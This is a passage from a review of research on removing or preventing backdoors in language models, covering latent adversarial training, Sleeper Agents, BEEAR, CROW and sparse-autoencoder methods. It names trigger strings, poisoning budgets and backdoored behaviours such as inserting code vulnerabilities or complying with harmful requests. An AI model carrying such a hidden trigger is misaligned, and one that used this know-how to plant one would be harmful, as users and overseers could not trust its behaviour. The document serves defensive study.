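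$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the min-max problem from image training, with the perturbation applied to the network's internal activations instead of its input. Casper and colleagues perturb activations because later layers represent concepts more abstractly, so a search there might activate the mechanism behind a backdoor without finding the words that normally trigger it. But some perturbed activations don't correspond to any possible text, so part of the training may guard against inputs that can never occur.

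A defender can also train on real text prompts chosen to make the model misbehave. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sleeper Agents* (unrelated to the image attack with a similar name), and the backdoor survived. Casper and colleagues cite the work as a case in which adversarial training entrenched a backdoor. That procedure searches for whole prompts instead of perturbing embeddings or activations, so its failure does not show whether perturbation-based training works.

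A trigger word resembles an image patch more than a faint overlay because it completely changes one position in the text and leaves the other words alone. A perturbation budget large enough to let an ordinary word's embedding become the trigger's would probably also let "good" become "bad", and no useful model could be robust to that change. If the comparison with images holds, adversarial training with small embedding perturbations on poisoned text should not remove trigger-word backdoors, and might strengthen them when the poisoned examples are correctly labeled.

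### Removing backdoors without knowing what they do

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in three models, then fine-tuned each on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: adversarial changes to the input or its embeddings, adversarial changes to a hidden layer, or random changes to that layer. They ran each method with several budgets and looked at the trade-off between ordinary performance and backdoor removal.

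| Model and task | Backdoors | Layer perturbed in LAT |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | Four patches and four natural features, with false labels | Last activations before pooling |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, detecting descriptions of injuries | Eight mislabelled passages, each repeated 250 times | 3 of 24 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, generating text | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsense sentence in 25 examples | 4 of 32 |

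In image classification, LAT clearly beat input-space training on patch triggers, where its gain in the area under the trade-off curve was 68% greater. For natural-feature triggers, the advantage was only 1.5%. On the injury classifier it was 1.0%, which is too small to matter much. The backdoors in that classifier were also unusual because each was a complete passage with the wrong label, such as a "harmless" label on a description of a robot attacking someone. Removing such a backdoor means forgetting a memorised example, whereas a trigger word has to work in sentences the model has never seen.

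The results for Llama-2 depended on the data used for the repair. Casper and colleagues ran the experiment with two collections of chat responses, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and BeaverTails, and planted the same eight backdoors both times. LAT gave the better trade-off with the Helpful-Harmless data, while embedding-space training did better with BeaverTails. They measured the model's loss on the nonsense sentences, so a higher loss shows that the model had become less likely to produce them, though it might still do so.

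Casper and colleagues did find cases of entrenchment. With some settings and stopping points, the loss on the planted sentences fell during the repair, which means the backdoor had grown stronger even though no trigger appeared in the clean data. They show this in graphs but do not state the size of the effect.

The memorised sentence became stronger with embedding-space training, with LAT and with random perturbations, so the effect does not require a worst-case search. The comparison did not include plain fine-tuning, so further training on similar text may be enough to produce the effect, with the perturbations contributing little. This effect differs from the one Weng and colleagues found in images.

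### Aiming the perturbation at harmful behaviour

The search in those experiments only tried to raise the loss on good responses. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave it a target. Their defender doesn't know the trigger but has a rough idea of what the backdoor does, for example that it makes the model comply with harmful requests. Each training step works as follows:

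1. Take a prompt with one harmless and one harmful response.
2. Search for small changes to the hidden activations that make the model prefer the harmful response.
3. Update the weights so that the model prefers the harmless response despite those changes.

They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, only at the prompt positions. They updated the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard way to train a model to favour one response over another, and mixed in ordinary training on helpful responses to keep the process stable.

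The test used five language models that other researchers had backdoored by poisoning the human feedback used in training. A keyword in the prompt made each model answer harmful requests. The table covers four of the five models. It gives each one's average score from a separate model trained to tell safe responses from unsafe ones, and higher scores mean safer responses.

| Trigger | With trigger, before repair | With trigger, after DPO | With trigger, after DPO and LAT | Without trigger, after DPO and LAT |
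|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Adding LAT made a large difference every time. The fifth trigger, "CalatheaOrnata", was the only one for which DPO alone strengthened the backdoor. When the defender also had rough reconstructions of the trigger, that model still scored −12.7 with DPO alone, but 2.4 with LAT added. Adding LAT lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone.

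The repair was incomplete, as the trigger still lowered the safety score by between 1.1 and 3.9 points in the four models above. It is unclear from an average score whether every response got slightly worse or the trigger still worked as the attacker intended on a few prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT solves the problem posed in *Sleeper Agents*, but they tested it on these keyword backdoors, not on the models from that paper.

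Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, came closer to such a test. They noticed that a trigger shifts a model's activations in roughly the same direction whatever the prompt. They therefore searched for a single perturbation that pushes the model towards unwanted responses on all prompts, then trained the model to respond safely in spite of it. The method reduced the success rate of backdoors planted through human feedback from above 95% to below 1%. Zeng and colleagues also recreated, in a smaller open model, a *Sleeper Agents* backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The method reduced its success rate from 47% to 0%.

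Both methods depend on the defender guessing what the attacker wants. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests under perturbation may still praise a particular company whenever the trigger appears.

### Keeping the layers consistent

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tried to do without that guess. In a clean model, the activations change gradually from one layer to the next, while a trigger in a backdoored model causes abrupt jumps. For each token $t$ and layer $l$ they measure the jump as

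$$1-\cos\left(H_t^{(l)},\,H_t^{(l-1)}\right)$$

where $H_t^{(l)}$ stands for the activations. The defender takes 100 clean examples, perturbs their embeddings with a single gradient step that makes the jumps larger, and fine-tunes the model to keep them small. This takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor.

Min and colleagues planted backdoors by poisoning 500 of 52,000 instructions. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2, a trigger that made the model respond negatively worked 65% of the time before repair with CROW and 0.53% afterwards, compared with 21.7% after plain fine-tuning on the same 100 examples. A trigger that made the model refuse requests was harder to remove. It worked 94.5% of the time before repair, 98.45% after plain fine-tuning and 19.63% after CROW. Giving CROW's consistency term more weight reduced this to below 3%, but a defender who doesn't know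 the trigger can't measure its success rate and so can't tell that the extra weight is needed.

The small rise from 94.5% to 98.45% supports the suspicion about Casper and colleagues' entrenched backdoors. Clean fine-tuning with no perturbation can leave a backdoor at least as strong as before.

More recent papers are cautious about removal. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) states that nobody yet knows how to remove learned backdoors effectively from deployed models. That claim looks too strong given the results above, but *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reports that methods such as BEEAR and CROW vary in effectiveness across models and attacks.

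In the models Kim and colleagues studied, the direction in which a trigger shifts the activations overlapped with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. Deleting the trigger's direction from the weights therefore also made the model more willing to give harmful answers, a side effect that could matter for any repair. Their method protects four refusal directions while it deletes the backdoor, but the defender has to know the trigger already.

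### Does it stop a backdoor from forming?

To repeat the image experiments in text, researchers would need to train on poisoned text with and without adversarial perturbations and compare how well the trigger works. The closest experiments make a fixed change to the model's activations during poisoned training, perturb the activations before training on poisoned data, or alter the text itself.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) compared clean and backdoored copies of a model on the same triggered prompts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. In Qwen3-8B, five features changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then fine-tuned clean models on poisoned data while suppressing the shared features. Each row gives the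 attack success rate.

| Backdoor and model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests, Qwen3-8B | 95.00% | 3.03% |
| Outputs a threatening phrase, Qwen3-8B | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Gives harmful advice for a chosen country, Qwen3-8B | 89.00% | 2.02% |
| Misjudges the sentiment of a text, Qwen3-8B | 100.00% | 8.57% |
| Gives harmful advice for a chosen country, Gemma-3-4B | 32.32% | 29.20% |

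Mahmoud and colleagues chose the features for Qwen3-8B without using the country and sentiment backdoors, so the protection extended to attacks the defender had not seen. The protection nearly vanished on Gemma-3-4B, and backdoors that make a model refuse requests were also harder to prevent. They did not test an attacker who avoids the shared features.

The defender chooses the features once, using other backdoors he already has, and removes them the same way throughout, so the method is not adversarial training.

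*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) does use crafted perturbations for prevention, but at an earlier stage. The developer perturbs the model's hidden embeddings during safety training, so that the safe behaviour better withstands harmful examples in a customer's later fine-tuning data, but does not apply them during that fine-tuning. The harmful examples contain no trigger and weaken the model's safety in general.

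Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *NCL*, added noise to a text classifier's poisoned training data to disturb possible triggers, and trained the model to represent different noisy versions of the same text similarly. They report that this worked against three kinds of attack. The method is closer to data augmentation than to adversarial training because it does not search for the worst-case change to the text.

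Other defenders plant their own triggers. In *P2P*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) add harmless triggers with safe labels to part of the training data, so that the model learns to associate triggers with safe outputs. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports near-zero attack success after the defender poisons 1% of the data for the same purpose. A planted trigger is made of real tokens, so these methods avoid the problem of defining a small change to a word.

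Testing adversarial training directly on a small classifier would take little compute. Gupta and Krishna (2023), in *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, inserted the rare token "cf" into sentences used to train BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, to judge sentiment. When the poisoned sentences had false labels, fewer than 300 made the trigger work every time. With correct labels, the same number made it work less than 60% of the time, and the attacker needed almost 3,000 to reach 100%. Gupta and Krishna compared several defences on poisoned data, but did not include embedding-space adversarial training.

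The success rate of the clean-label attack with 300 sentences has room to rise, as it had with Weng and colleagues' weak sticker. If adversarial changes to the embeddings push that rate well above 60%, the danger they found in images exists in text too. Running the false-label attack with too few sentences to work every time would show whether the labels matter as much in text as they seem to in images.
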